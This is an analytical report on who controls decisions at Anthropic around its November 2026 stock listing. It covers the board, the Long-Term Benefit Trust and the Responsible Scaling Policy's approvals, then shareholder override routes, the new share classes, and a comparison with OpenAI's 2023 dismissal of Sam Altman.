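A majority on Anthropic's board matters only for decisions that reach the board, and executives make most commercial decisions without a vote. The table shows who took part in three kinds of decision before the November 2026 listing.

| Decision | Executives | Board | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a model | Test the model, choose safeguards and normally decide on release | Can take the decision over, and must approve certain risky cases | Advises, and must also approve those risky cases |
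| Raising money | Negotiate with investors and lenders | Must approve new stock | Receives notice if half or more of the voting power is to change hands |
| Weakening the safety policy | Propose the change | Must approve it | Gives its views before the board decides |

### Releasing a model

Delaware law does not require a board to vote on a new product, so Anthropic's executives can normally test a model, set its price and release it themselves. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day before it began presenting its shares to investors. The Trust's three directors would have needed a fourth director's vote to delay either release.

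Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks from AI, makes an exception for some risky models. Since February 2026 it has required Risk Reports, which assess a model's overall risk and its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what other companies' models already make possible. If a new Claude model could help someone build a biological weapon, but a competitor already sells a model that gives the same help, the overall risk is high and the marginal risk is low.

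According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic needs approval from both the board and the Trust if it relies partly on low marginal risk to justify going ahead. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a product. It makes them stronger in one respect than the directors they elect, because the chief executive could use the deadlock vote to win approval from a board split three to three, but he has no vote among the trustees.

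The veto covers few cases, however, because executives need neither the marginal argument nor the extra approval if they conclude that their safeguards make the overall risk acceptable. The veto also comes from a company policy rather than the charter. thezvi's second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counts these approvals among the policy's few commitments that seem to matter, but notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

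A vote on public release may also come too late. Anthropic's staff use its models before customers do, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates that internal use as the more likely source of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company has a separate review before it deploys a model internally, and directors who wanted control over this risk would have to be involved at that stage.

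#### Taking the decision away from executives

A board majority can withdraw authority it has delegated. For example, it could pass a resolution requiring board approval before any model above a certain capability level is used inside or outside the company.

If a resolution requires the board to approve a release, a tied vote would leave the model unreleased. Without that requirement, the release can go ahead unless a majority votes to delay it.

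The Trust's four directors could have passed this resolution during their 38-day majority in 2026. It would have done little for them after Jay Kreps left, because the chief executive could have broken a tie in favour of release. He and his two allies could also have used his tie-breaking vote to repeal the resolution.

A bylaw requiring five votes to approve a release could have lasted longer, but only if repealing it also required five votes. Otherwise, the other directors could have repealed it before voting on the release.

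Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that, under the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the company's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee can therefore intervene without winning a vote of the full board. The same terms gave the nonprofit sole authority to appoint and remove the company's directors, which suggests that investors cannot dismiss a director for supporting a halt.

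### Raising money

Executives find investors and negotiate terms, but the company cannot issue new stock without board approval. Under the September 2026 charter, a simple majority of directors could issue stock that the charter had already authorised, according to loops. Issuing more than that also required a charter amendment, and therefore a shareholder vote.

Four Trust-appointed directors voting together could refuse a financing, and might do so if an investor wanted faster releases in return for its money. If the Trust had appointed only three directors, they could lose to the deadlock vote.

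The trustees themselves had no vote on a financing. The 2024 charter entitled them only to five days' notice before half or more of the voting power changed hands. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that he would have preferred a 2% threshold, but did not know how much trouble this would cause the company.

If Anthropic sold $30 billion of new voting stock and was worth $900 billion after the sale, the investors would receive about 3.3% of the votes, assuming every share carries one vote. The Trust would get notice of that sale under Stein-Perlman's threshold but not under the charter's. Investors can also supply large sums without gaining any votes. Google and Amazon, for example, receive non-voting Class N stock under the listing plan, as thezvi notes.

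When a deal needs board approval, the Trust's directors should learn of it before the five-day notice period begins. The notice is more useful when existing shareholders sell their shares to someone else, because the board may have no vote on such a sale, but then a board majority might not be able to stop the sale either.

#### Transferring a model

The September 2026 charter also required Anthropic to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The published descriptions do not include the capability threshold or the notice period.

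A transfer is probably different from an ordinary release. Customers normally send requests to a Claude model and receive its answers without getting a copy of it. If Anthropic sold another company the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the buyer could run it without Anthropic's safeguards. The charter seems aimed at transfers of this kind. If so, Anthropic could release its most powerful model to millions of people without giving the Trust any notice under the charter.

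#### Spending commitments that outlast a vote

A commercial decision can limit what a later board can do about safety. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic owed about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements lasting seven to ten years, most of which it could not cancel. That total includes $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage".

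Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, less than a third of the $450 billion. It therefore needs years of revenue or new investment to pay for the rest. A later majority could still vote to delay a model, but the company would have to keep paying its computing bills while giving up sales. Directors who want the company to be able to afford a long delay need to examine these contracts when it signs them, even though they may look like ordinary commercial strategy.

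### Weakening a safety policy

No law requires Anthropic to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy or prescribes how to change it. The company set its own procedure when it introduced the policy in 2023. Executives propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The trustees can object, but the board can go ahead anyway.

#### The February 2026 rewrite

The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

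Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. An executive told Time that "unilateral commitments" made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

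The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stops, its competitors will still build dangerous models, and a company that takes safety seriously will have less influence over them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued that specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals would work better.

The objection is that people had relied on the promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the old rule in practice. But he argued that the company had still broken its word, and that this would make future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. A pledge to pause is also most valuable when competitors are moving fast, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue.

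#### What the board and the Trust did

Under the company's procedure, the board should have approved the rewrite after hearing the trustees' views. No account of the directors' votes or the trustees' advice appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected.

Semafor attributed a defence of the new approach to an unnamed board member who had written against "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Even if the attribution is right, one director's opinion does not show how the others voted or whether the Trust appointed that director.

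The Trust-appointed directors could not have stopped the rewrite on their own. When it took effect, they held at most three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could have broken a tie. Chris Liddell, presumably one of the three, had joined only 11 days earlier. If the board voted before he arrived, the Trust's appointees had two of the five votes.

There is also no sign that they wanted to stop it. They may have thought that the old promise was unworkable, or that the new reports and approvals were worth more than a rule the company might abandon under pressure.

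#### New powers for the trustees

The rewrite reduced Anthropic's commitments but gave the trustees a larger role in some decisions. Version 3.2, adopted on 29 April 2026, let the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report. It also required the company to brief the trustees regularly and get their approval for its choice of outside reviewers.

This could help with one of the Trust's main weaknesses, the trustees' lack of expertise in AI safety. A trustee who doubts a safety assessment can ask for a specialist's opinion and reject a reviewer who seems too close to the company. The reviewer's findings could then persuade directors, but neither the reviewer nor the trustees could order a delay.

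Anthropic made this change 15 days after the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board. The dates alone do not show whether the new majority asked for it or executives had planned it earlier.

Since these powers come from the policy, a board majority could remove them by the same procedure. The trustees would have a right to object and could replace the directors they appoint, but could not veto the amendment. Their powers under the policy are supposed to supplement their board majority, but depend partly on keeping it.

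### Who could dismiss the chief executive

In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", even after it had appointed a majority of the board.

A board majority can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive, unless the bylaws or an agreement with investors sets a further requirement. The executive's employment contract may provide compensation, but it does not normally let them keep the job against the board's wishes.

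The trustees would have to work through the directors they elect. If the trustees lost confidence in the chief executive, they could explain why to those directors and ask them to act. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who would also have to decide for themselves whether to act.

#### Why directors cannot simply follow instructions

Delaware law does not let directors delegate their judgement to the stockholder who elected them. They owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders as a whole, and a director elected by one class of stock has no separate duty to put that class first.

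The Delaware Court of Chancery dealt with a conflict of this kind in *In re Trados* (2013). Trados, a software company, had agreed to a $60 million sale that gave preferred stockholders most of the money and common stockholders nothing. Because several directors worked for venture capital funds that owned preferred stock, the court required the directors to prove that the deal was fair to the common stockholders. The directors won only because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale.

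Anthropic's Trust has no money at stake, so its directors do not face the same financial conflict, but they still have to decide for themselves. Suppose the trustees ask four directors to dismiss the chief executive because he released a model too early. A director who votes for dismissal merely because the trustees asked has not made an informed decision, and could lose the protection that the law gives PBC directors. A director who votes for dismissal after studying the safety tests and hearing the chief executive's explanation is much more likely to keep that protection.

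The trustees' opinion will still matter to directors. As TheWrap put it, directors will not easily forget who nominated them and why, and they know that the trustees can remove them. Anthropic intended some of this pressure. It wrote in 2023 that a majority of the board would eventually be accountable to the Trust "as well as to stockholders".

The trustees can also use public commentary to influence decisions. They contributed the closing commentary to the 2026 edition of the *Public Benefit Report*, which Anthropic plans to publish every year (Anthropic, 2026). A critical commentary could embarrass executives and alert investors to a dispute, but it would not change a board vote.

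#### Whether Trust-appointed directors have overruled management

There appears to be no public case of Trust-appointed directors overruling Anthropic's management. The company delayed its Mythos model earlier in 2026, but there is no report that directors forced Dario Amodei to delay it.

Executives may have privately withdrawn a plan after hearing that four directors would oppose it, and the company would have had little reason to announce the withdrawal. The Trust's appointees have also had few opportunities to win an ordinary vote against all the other directors, because they were a majority for only 38 days.

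### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is the best-known example of directors using a formal majority against the chief executive of an AI company. At the time, a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. The members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

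On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair. Four votes were a majority of the six, so the result would have been the same if Altman and Brockman had voted against it. (Time counts only three directors behind the dismissal, perhaps because Sutskever soon changed his mind.)

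Investors had no vote because the nonprofit had no shareholders and its directors chose their own successors. The directors also had no duty to increase investors' profits. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI but could not overturn the decision or elect a new board.

#### How the majority lost control

Brockman resigned the same day. The dismissal threatened OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion, and many employees held valuable equity. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

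This made it easy for employees to leave together. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The remaining directors still had the legal right to refuse. But if nearly all the employees left, the directors would control a company that could no longer do its work, while its researchers continued much the same work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

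#### What would be similar at Anthropic

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, was less certain than the company's general counsel that Anthropic would avoid a similar crisis. She told TheWrap that she could imagine one happening there, although she thought the company had made stability a priority.

As at OpenAI, a majority of Anthropic's directors can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's employees also own valuable stock, and competitors would be eager to hire them. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so if the same share of staff left as threatened to leave OpenAI, about 4,800 people would go. Few employers could hire that many at once, but losing a few dozen leading researchers might make the directors reconsider the dismissal.

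If Dario Amodei were dismissed, he would have more at stake than Altman did, and more influence afterward. Altman had no direct equity in OpenAI in 2023. Amodei held about 245 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. His six co-founders all left OpenAI too, and his sister is the company's president. The Trust's directors would need to know in advance who could run the company if some of them left with him.

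#### What would be different

Anthropic's directors owe duties to stockholders, which OpenAI's nonprofit directors did not, so they are more likely to be sued over a dismissal that costs investors money. The safe harbour for PBC directors could protect them.

Anthropic's Trust might also find it easier to hold its position. No separate body could replace the OpenAI directors who gave in, and the terms of Altman's return included a new board. If employee pressure forced all four Trust-appointed directors to resign from Anthropic's board, the trustees could still elect four successors who supported the dismissal. The employees would then have to persuade the trustees too, though a threat to leave might work equally well on them.

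Anthropic's board would face less immediate financial pressure than OpenAI's did. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft for funding and computing power, while Anthropic has several large suppliers and enough cash to operate for some time without new investors. But its long-term computing contracts would make a prolonged loss of staff or customers very expensive.

Directors who want change would also have a narrower majority at Anthropic than they had at OpenAI. OpenAI's majority had four votes against two, so it could have lost one and still tied. Anthropic's Trust-appointed directors have at most four votes against three, so if one of them changed their mind, as Sutskever did, the other side could reinstate the chief executive.

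## How shareholders could override the Trust before the listing

Before the listing, a large enough group of shareholders could apparently change the Trust even if every trustee objected. Anthropic disclosed this power when it announced the Trust in 2023 and called it a "failsafe". But other shareholders could not vote out the Trust-appointed directors merely for dismissing a chief executive.

### Why Anthropic gave shareholders this power

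Morley and colleagues described three ways to make changes that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could both agree to the change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could both agree to it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders, meaning a required share of votes larger than one half, could make the change without the trustees.

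The stockholder supermajority is the only failsafe. The time limit on changes by trustees and directors makes sense because, without it, the trustees could have rewritten the rules with directors they had chosen.

The lawyers' main reason for the failsafe was that the Trust was new and its design might contain mistakes. Stockholders needed some protection against the trustees. Because trustees choose their own successors, trustees who appointed unqualified friends as directors could otherwise stay in place for years.

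They also explained why the required supermajority would grow. Anthropic would learn from experience how well the Trust worked, so it would have less need to revise it. More powerful AI would also make it more important that the company could not easily abandon the Trust.

Shareholders could use the failsafe without showing that the trustees had done anything wrong. They could use it against trustees who had neglected their duties, but also against trustees whose appointed directors had delayed a profitable model for good reasons. Trustees who did their job well were protected only by the size of the required vote.

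### The votes required

In 2023, Anthropic did not say what percentage of the shareholder vote was needed to override the Trust. Zach Stein-Perlman found percentages in the company's charter in 2024 and quoted them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. They applied to amending the charter's provisions on the Trust, and shareholders could meet them in either of two ways. The March 2025 charter kept the higher figures.

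| Route | Votes required at first | Votes required later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General route | At least 75% of all votes | At least 85% of all votes |
| Three-group route (all three groups must agree) | A majority of the founders' voting common stock | At least 75% of it |
| | A majority of Series A preferred stock | At least 50% of it |
| | A majority of other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of it |

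Series A is the preferred stock Anthropic sold in its first major funding round. Neither route counted non-voting preferred stock, and the general route also excluded any votes attached to the Trust's Class T stock.

The higher figures took effect one year after the Trust became entitled to elect a majority of the board. Stein-Perlman dated that entitlement to November 2024, so the increase came in November 2025.

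He noticed that this did not match Anthropic's 2023 statement that the required supermajorities would increase as the Trust's power phased in. In the charter they increased only once, a year after the phase-in had finished, and until then the three-group route needed only simple majorities. He thought Anthropic's description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter, but that it might refer to the Trust Agreement instead.

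### An invented example

The shareholding below is invented and does not represent Anthropic's. Each share has one vote.

| Shareholders | Votes (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| Seven founders, with 40 million votes each | 280 |
| Employees and others with voting common stock | 120 |
| Series A investors | 100 |
| Other investors with voting preferred stock | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 |

Under the later thresholds, the general route needs 850 million votes, so shareholders with more than 150 million votes can block it. The three-group route needs 210 million founder votes, 50 million Series A votes and 375 million votes from the other preferred investors. Opponents can block it with more than 70 million founder votes, more than 50 million Series A votes, or more than 125 million of the other preferred votes.

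| Shareholders who object | Their votes (millions) | Can they block the general route? | Can they block the three-group route? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two founders | 80 | No | Yes |
| Four founders | 160 | Yes | Yes |
| All the employees and other common shareholders | 120 | No | No |
| Two founders with all those common shareholders | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| A Series A investor | 60 | No | Yes |
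| A later preferred investor | 160 | Yes | Yes |

Opponents of an override must block both routes to protect the Trust, which four founders can do. If only two founders object, they can stop the three-group route, but everyone else can still use the general route with 920 million votes.

The three-group route needs much less overall support. It can succeed with as few as 635 million votes, or 63.5% of the total, if they come from the right shareholders. Employees have no say in it. Under the earlier thresholds, just over 440 million votes were enough, so shareholders with a minority of the votes could have met the requirement.

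### Who held the votes

Some of Anthropic's largest investors could not vote to override the Trust. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that Google and Amazon owned no voting shares, and that their stock would not count in a supermajority vote on the Trust's rules. He said the same of holders of Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed.

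This kept two powerful companies from voting against the Trust, but it also concentrated the votes among fewer shareholders. Suppose the invented company also had 400 million non-voting shares. The 850 million votes needed for the general route would then equal about 61% of all its shares, and the 635 million needed for the three-group route would equal about 45%.

Anthropic's founders may have held enough votes to block both routes. If each of the seven held about 245 million shares, as Dario Amodei did, together they held about 1.7 billion, or 13% of the roughly 13.25 billion shares outstanding after the listing. If at least 14% of all shares were non-voting, the founders would have had more than 15% of the votes, enough to block the general route. Google's and Amazon's holdings could well have accounted for that many non-voting shares.

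Founders may also have controlled votes on shares they did not own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Those votes could count towards the general route, but they might not count towards the founders' part of the three-group route, because that part covered stock "held by the Founders".

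If this estimate is roughly right, investors could not have overridden the Trust without support from at least some founders. A founder who believed in the Trust could have helped protect it from investors who wanted faster releases. But the trustees would have had much less protection in a dispute that put founders and investors on the same side, such as one over whether to dismiss Dario Amodei.

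### The 75% board vote

A charter amendment affecting the Trust also needed the 75% board vote. On a board of five, 75% is 3.75 directors, so four had to agree. Two Trust-appointed directors could therefore block an amendment by voting together. Two could also block an amendment on a full board of six or seven.

With a vacancy, the result depends on whether the rule counted authorised seats or serving directors.

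| Board | Votes needed if serving directors count | Directors who can block it | Votes needed if seats count | Directors who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five seats, all filled | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Five seats, one vacant | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Six seats, all filled | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Seven seats, all filled | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Seven seats, one vacant | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

Stein-Perlman described the rule as 75% of the board, which could mean 75% of all seats or only of serving directors. The clause that created the deadlock vote defined any "proportion of the directors" as a proportion of the directors' votes. An empty seat has no vote, so this suggests that only serving directors counted. But the 61% rule expressly referred to "then serving" directors, and Anthropic's lawyers might have used those words in the 75% rule too if that was what they meant.

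The difference mattered most between May 2024 and May 2025, when Jay Kreps was the Trust's only appointee on a board with four directors and one empty seat. He could have blocked an amendment alone if the rule counted all five seats, but would have needed another director's support if it counted only the filled ones. After Reed Hastings joined, the board always had at least two Trust appointees, enough to block an amendment on either reading.

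On a board split three to three, the chief executive's deadlock vote could not overcome this, because it would bring the total to only four votes out of seven, or 57%.

The Trust's directors could therefore protect its place in the charter without a majority of the board, as long as they stayed on the board and agreed that the amendment was wrong. The trustees could replace a director who supported the amendment, but only before the board voted.

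### Whether the charter contained an override

In October 2026, loops read the charter as amended that September and found no provision letting other shareholders override the Trust. This finding seems to contradict both the thresholds that Stein-Perlman quoted and Anthropic's description of the failsafe. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar problem in the earlier charter, where one article set the votes needed to change the Trust's provisions but another seemed to stop Anthropic from taking away the Trust's powers while Class T stock existed.

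The thresholds are compatible with loops's conclusion because a charter amendment has to meet several conditions. One is section 242's requirement of a class vote on amendments that would harm a class's powers, and a charter generally cannot remove that requirement. Because the Trust holds all the Class T stock, an amendment that cut the number of directors it can elect would need its consent, even if every other shareholder and every director supported the change.

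On this reading, the general route required 85% of the votes, but those votes alone were not enough. The threshold could still protect the Trust's purpose from the trustees. If they agreed to give up the Trust's powers, perhaps because executives had won them over, a bare majority of shareholders could not complete the change.

#### How shareholders could have used the Trust Agreement

loops concluded that the override must be in the Trust Agreement. Morley and colleagues supported this in 2023. They wrote that the charter, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the company and the Trust shared a "single, harmonized" set of amendment processes, including the stockholder supermajority.

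An override might therefore have worked like this:

1. Enough shareholders vote to amend the Trust Agreement so that they can replace the trustees.
2. They appoint new trustees, who now control the Class T stock.
3. The new trustees remove the Trust's directors from the board and elect others.

The charter would not change, so the 75% board vote would not apply. The Trust would keep its stock and its four seats, but people acceptable to the shareholders would decide who filled those seats.

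This sequence is only a possibility, since it depends on terms that Anthropic had not published. The Trust Agreement might not let shareholders replace trustees, or it might require a different vote from the one in the charter. The thresholds come from earlier versions of the charter, and loops did not say whether the September 2026 amendment had kept them.

A merger might have been another way to override the Trust. Delaware law lets a merger agreement convert a company's existing shares into something else, and it does not automatically give each class of stock a separate vote on the merger, though a charter can require one. Stein-Perlman thought the charter's other protections for Class T stock looked good, but he did not know whether they covered every workaround.

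#### Converting Class T stock

Under the September 2026 charter, converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock would have ended the Trust's special rights. If its single Class T share had become one ordinary share, the Trust would have had one vote among billions and no right to elect its own directors.

Conversion needed the consent of both the Trust and other shareholders, so they could use it if they all agreed that the Trust was no longer necessary, for example because governments had begun to regulate AI effectively. Shareholders could use it against unwilling trustees only if they could replace those trustees first.

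The charter also restricted transfers of Class T stock, but did not treat the Trust's entry into the Voting Agreement as a transfer. This exemption could mean that the agreement gave someone else a say in how the Trust voted, but it may equally be standard wording that the lawyers included as a precaution.

### Whether the Trust was powerless

Stein-Perlman made the best-known case against the Trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which he wrote before he had obtained the charter. He wrote that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If stockholders could easily change the Trust, it would keep its right to elect directors only while they approved of its choices.

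He thought this power could matter even if shareholders never used it. Trustees who expected to lose their authority might avoid choosing a director who would delay an important model. An outsider would see no conflict and might conclude that the system was working.

He also treated Anthropic's secrecy as evidence that the Trust might be weak. The company could have published the percentages without revealing the rest of the Trust Agreement, and he could think of no good reason to withhold them unless they made the Trust look weak. He wanted the public to be able to judge how much power the Trust had, but did not argue that it should have as much as possible.

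A company can have more ordinary reasons to keep a contract private, such as protecting confidential terms or avoiding helping a hostile buyer plan a takeover. These reasons do not apply well to the percentages, and anyone could already see the charter's percentages by ordering a copy from Delaware.

#### What Stein-Perlman later conceded

The charter reassured him a little. He found no major problems in it, and he thought the 75% board vote requirement would protect the Trust well against charter amendments once the Trust had elected three of the five directors. He warned that he was not a lawyer and might have missed a loophole.

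He later withdrew two more of his criticisms, at least tentatively. After trying to work out who owned Anthropic's voting stock, he decided that the thresholds were probably very reasonable, although he could not establish how many votes each investor had. He had also worried that some stockholders could use their right to enforce the Trust to take it over. Someone independent of the company told him that this right was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules, but he had not checked this himself.

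His main objection remained, because he still had not seen the Trust Agreement.

#### What investors' behaviour suggests

Another argument that the Trust is weak is that Google and Amazon seem unlikely to have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic if a few trustees with no money at stake could stop the company's work for months or years. On this view, the investors must have known that they could prevent it.

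However, investors often accept a small risk of losing everything. An investment with a 95% chance of tripling in value and a 5% chance of becoming worthless because the company stops developing AI would still be very attractive, since it returns 2.85 times the original sum on average. Google and Amazon may have thought a long pause was unlikely. They also had no votes in the failsafe, so their willingness to invest is weak evidence of how easily other shareholders could use it.

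Before the listing, the Trust could elect four directors, two of whom could block a charter amendment against it, and an override probably needed support from founders as well as investors. "Powerless" is therefore too strong a description. But the trustees' independence was least secure when founders and investors both opposed them, and the Trust Agreement might have let those shareholders act without the board.

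### Whether the Trust Agreement is public

On 7 October 2026, loops urged Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement at once, and thought it might do so as part of the listing.

The terms were still secret two weeks later, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The article described a trust with enormous influence over the company and the power to block important decisions, which is almost the opposite of what Stein-Perlman had originally suspected.

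Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October, with 33 exhibits. US securities rules require such a company to file its charter, its material contracts and any voting trust agreement. The Trust Agreement could fall within these rules, although the Trust is not an ordinary voting trust, in which shareholders transfer their stock to someone else to vote. Rijo's article on the exhibits highlights financial arrangements with Broadcom, Google and Amazon. It is unconfirmed whether the exhibits include the Trust Agreement.

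The text would show whether a supermajority of shareholders could have replaced the trustees directly, and whether the board had any say. If shareholders could do this without the board, the Trust's four board seats would not have protected it from them.

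## What the stock market listing changes: founders, employees and the Trust

Anthropic sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and they began trading on 19 November 2026. Companies normally replace their charter when the sale closes, usually within a few days of the first trade. The exact date Anthropic's charter changed is unconfirmed, but on the first day of trading The Tech Portal described the founders and the Trust as already holding the special shares planned for the listing.

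The main terms stayed the same while Anthropic prepared the listing. A draft prospectus seen by Reuters in September gave the seven co-founders 50.1% of general shareholder votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The public filing of 26 October and the amended prospectus of November kept that percentage.

### The five share classes

As a private company, Anthropic had common stock and several series of preferred stock. The listing plan has five classes of common stock.

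| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | Full | One per share on general matters |
| N | Strategic business partners, including Google and Amazon | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Trust, which holds one share | None | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who fill most of the board's seats |
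| F | Founder LLC, which holds one share | None | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A vote on a few special matters |

Class N stock generally becomes Class A stock when its holder transfers it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Google sold 100 million Class N shares to an unrelated pension fund, the pension fund would receive 100 million votes. Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* says the public benefit fund will hold Class N stock so that it does not vote.

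On thezvi's reading, Class E gives employees votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Suppose two engineers each own 100,000 Class A shares, and one has pledged half while the other has pledged none. They have equal say in a general vote, but on a matter open to Class E, the engineer who pledged has nearly all of their combined votes.

### How one share keeps 50.1% of the general vote

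The Class F share's voting power rises whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock. If all the Class A shares together carry A votes, the Class F share must carry F votes, where:

F ÷ (F + A) = 0.501

Solving for F gives:

**F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A**

The 980 million shares sold in the offering therefore added about 984 million votes to the Class F share. The new shares are about 7.4% of the roughly 13.25 billion outstanding. The buyers would have about 3.7% of the general vote if every outstanding share were Class A, but their actual percentage is somewhat higher because Class N shares do not vote.

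The founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times, but their voting power does not depend on the size of their stake. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, says Anthropic told investors that this voting power would not shrink. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote if they gave all of that away.

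#### How the founders decide its vote

Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote and that a majority decides how to use the Class F share.

Any four of the seven founders can therefore control the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. They would win a general vote even if the other three founders and every public investor opposed them. A founder outvoted inside Founder LLC could still vote their own Class A shares the other way, but each founder's Class A shares carry only about 1% of the general vote.

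Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021. The company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder, but he is not a member of Founder LLC and has no say over the Class F share.

As founders leave, fewer people are needed to direct the share. If the majority rule stays the same, three of five members could do it, or two of three. Six or four members could split evenly, and published accounts of the filing do not describe a way to break a tie. Public investors might not be able to take advantage of a tie, because under Delaware's default rule a shareholder meeting needs holders of a majority of the votes to attend, and Class A has only 49.9%.

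### What the founders can decide alone

Founder LLC can choose all three directors whom the Trust does not elect. One of them is Yasmin Razavi, whose vote could be decisive while a Trust seat was empty. Before the listing, only investors with preferred stock could replace her. Now the founders can decline to re-elect her. She may still vote independently, but her seat no longer gives investors separate representation on the board.

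The founders may also be able to change the company's bylaws. Section 109 of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives shareholders this power, and a general vote would be enough unless the charter requires more. If the bylaws set the board's quorum, Founder LLC could reduce it from four to three and so defeat a boycott by three Trust-appointed directors.

Under Delaware's default rules, the founders would also have enough votes to remove a Trust-appointed director for cause, such as fraud. The director could ask a court to decide whether the cause was genuine.

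Founder LLC cannot run the company through shareholder votes. A merger or an ordinary charter amendment needs the board's approval first, so four Trust-appointed directors voting together could block either one. If the board approves, the founders could still block the proposal by voting against it as shareholders. Public investors cannot approve or block a general matter unless the founders are divided or choose not to vote.

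### How secure the Trust's majority is

The Trust's majority is still a majority of authorised seats, as NDTV Profit's account of the October filing confirms, so an empty Trust seat does not breach the rule. Counting authorised seats protects the Trust if the board grows, because a majority of a nine-seat board is five seats and the Trust would have to gain one. But the founders could fill their own new seat at once, while the Trust might take months to fill its empty seats. If the Trust still had only three directors and the founders had elected four, the founders' directors would win ordinary votes by four to three.

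One of the Trust's four seats may be less secure than the others. thezvi says that the Class T directors form a majority "except one of those seats is trickier". In its own summary, quoted by International Business Times, Anthropic says that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove these directors, which also leaves room for an exception. The Tech Portal counts all four as elected by the Class T share.

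The nature of the exception is unconfirmed, but even a small one could matter because the Trust would lose its majority if it lost control of one seat. If the founders had to approve the fourth director, for example, they could reject candidates until the trustees proposed someone acceptable to them, and the Trust could be sure of only three of the seven votes. Requiring the fourth director to have particular experience would do much less harm, because the Trust would still make the choice.

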